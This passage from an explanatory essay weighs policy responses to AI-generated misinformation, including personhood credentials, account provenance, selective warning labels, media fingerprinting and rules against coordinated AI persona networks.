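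Engadget's article objected that Mosseri's plan hands Meta's problem to camera makers. That is fair, but he proposed more than signing. BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting 'real media' rather than AI content* quotes him as saying that labels are only part of the solution, and that platforms need to show where an account is, when its owner created it and what else it has posted. Those details are evidence about conduct and would help a reader assess the flood post whether or not anyone signed the photograph.

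### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could also certify that users are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products add to the problem the tokens address.

A trusted body, such as a government, would give each eligible person, perhaps anyone with a tax number, at most one token. The person's device would then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that they hold a token. Each website would receive a different pseudonym for that person, which would stay the same on that site, so a discussion forum could allow one verified account per person without learning anyone's name. Even if the websites and the issuing body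 shared their records, they couldn't link the pseudonyms. The scheme relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography.

Limiting accounts to one per token would do a lot to shrink coordinated networks. A troll farm with 300 workers running 5,000 accounts on one platform could keep only 300, unless it bought or stole other people's tokens. If the platform recognised tokens from five issuers, each worker might get five, and the limit would be 1,500. An operator with one token couldn't run a thousand AI personas. Honest people could still use a chatbot to write their posts, so the limit would burden them less than a rule that checks how they write. Kunst and colleagues warn that checks on typing would discriminate against people who rely on AI for accessibility, such as non-native speakers.

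Personhood tokens would do nothing about a lone deepfake, a scam call or a false caption. They would also do nothing about cyborg propaganda, because its supporters are all real people.

The main worry is privacy. The issuer has to know who people are when it gives out the tokens, and users have to trust that nobody can trace them afterwards, which dissidents have most reason to doubt. Adler and colleagues themselves list unequal access, loss of free expression, too much power for issuers and websites, and attacks on the system as risks. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no identity documents, that fingerprints and face scans raise privacy problems, and that thieves can hijack verified accounts. They suggest renewing the check from time to time and letting verified people post anonymously.

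Making the token optional would reduce the harm, but accounts without one would come under more suspicion as more people got one, just as unsigned photographs would if signing became common. Having no token may be worse. Adler and colleagues fear that websites overwhelmed by AI accounts will demand legal identification, which ties people's names to what they do online.

### Combining the rules

The two sides agree on some measures. Simon, Altay and Mercier think fears about AI misinformation are overblown, but they still support norms for disclosing AI use and systems for recording where content came from. Platforms already combine the approaches. Gao and colleagues studied 40 popular platforms and found that just over two-thirds had stated rules for AI content. Most of those platforms extended their existing content rules to AI material and also asked for disclosure.

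A more careful mixture would separate marks that machines read from warnings that people see. Generators would put an invisible mark on everything they produce, including the bakery's rabbit, so that platforms and investigators could detect it. Anyone curious could look up how a picture was made, and the EU's draft distinction between "AI generated" and "AI modified" would help them tell an invented wedding from a retouched photo of a real one. Visible warnings would appear only where deception is likely, for example on a realistic AI video presented as footage of a missile strike.

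When all the deception in the invented feed concerned breaking events, only 108 of its 4,020 AI-made posts were about those events, including all 100 deceptive ones. Warnings on those 108 posts would cover every deceptive AI-made post, just as labels on all 4,020 would, but would leave 3,912 honest posts unmarked.

The other 100 deceptive posts in that example used no AI, so catching them takes a different tool. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that platforms and fact-checkers share fingerprints of known real, fake and deceptive media. Once a fact-checker had traced the flood photograph, every platform could recognise it and show when and where it originated. This works only after somebody has checked the media, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it may leave fact-checkers, journalists and platforms dealing with harms that AI companies make possible.

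The rest of the mixture would be a coordination rule with outside audits, and harm rules for fraud, impersonation and intimate images. The coordination rule should target hidden control, however much AI text is involved. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) points out that a large volume of AI-generated political content is not necessarily a swarm. A party that openly posts a hundred chatbot-written leaflets would not break the rule. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank affiliated with ITIF, likewise prefers targeted responses to misinformation, deepfakes and violations of rights over broad labelling.

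Selective warnings also have a drawback, because a platform that warns only about likely deception is accusing someone. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* cites a study of TikTok's warning labels on Covid videos, in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a label although their information was benign, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had no label. A wrong "likely to mislead" warning is more serious than a wrong "AI info" label because it can damage the poster's reputation. Platforms would have to explain each warning and let the poster respond with evidence, such as the original file from the camera.
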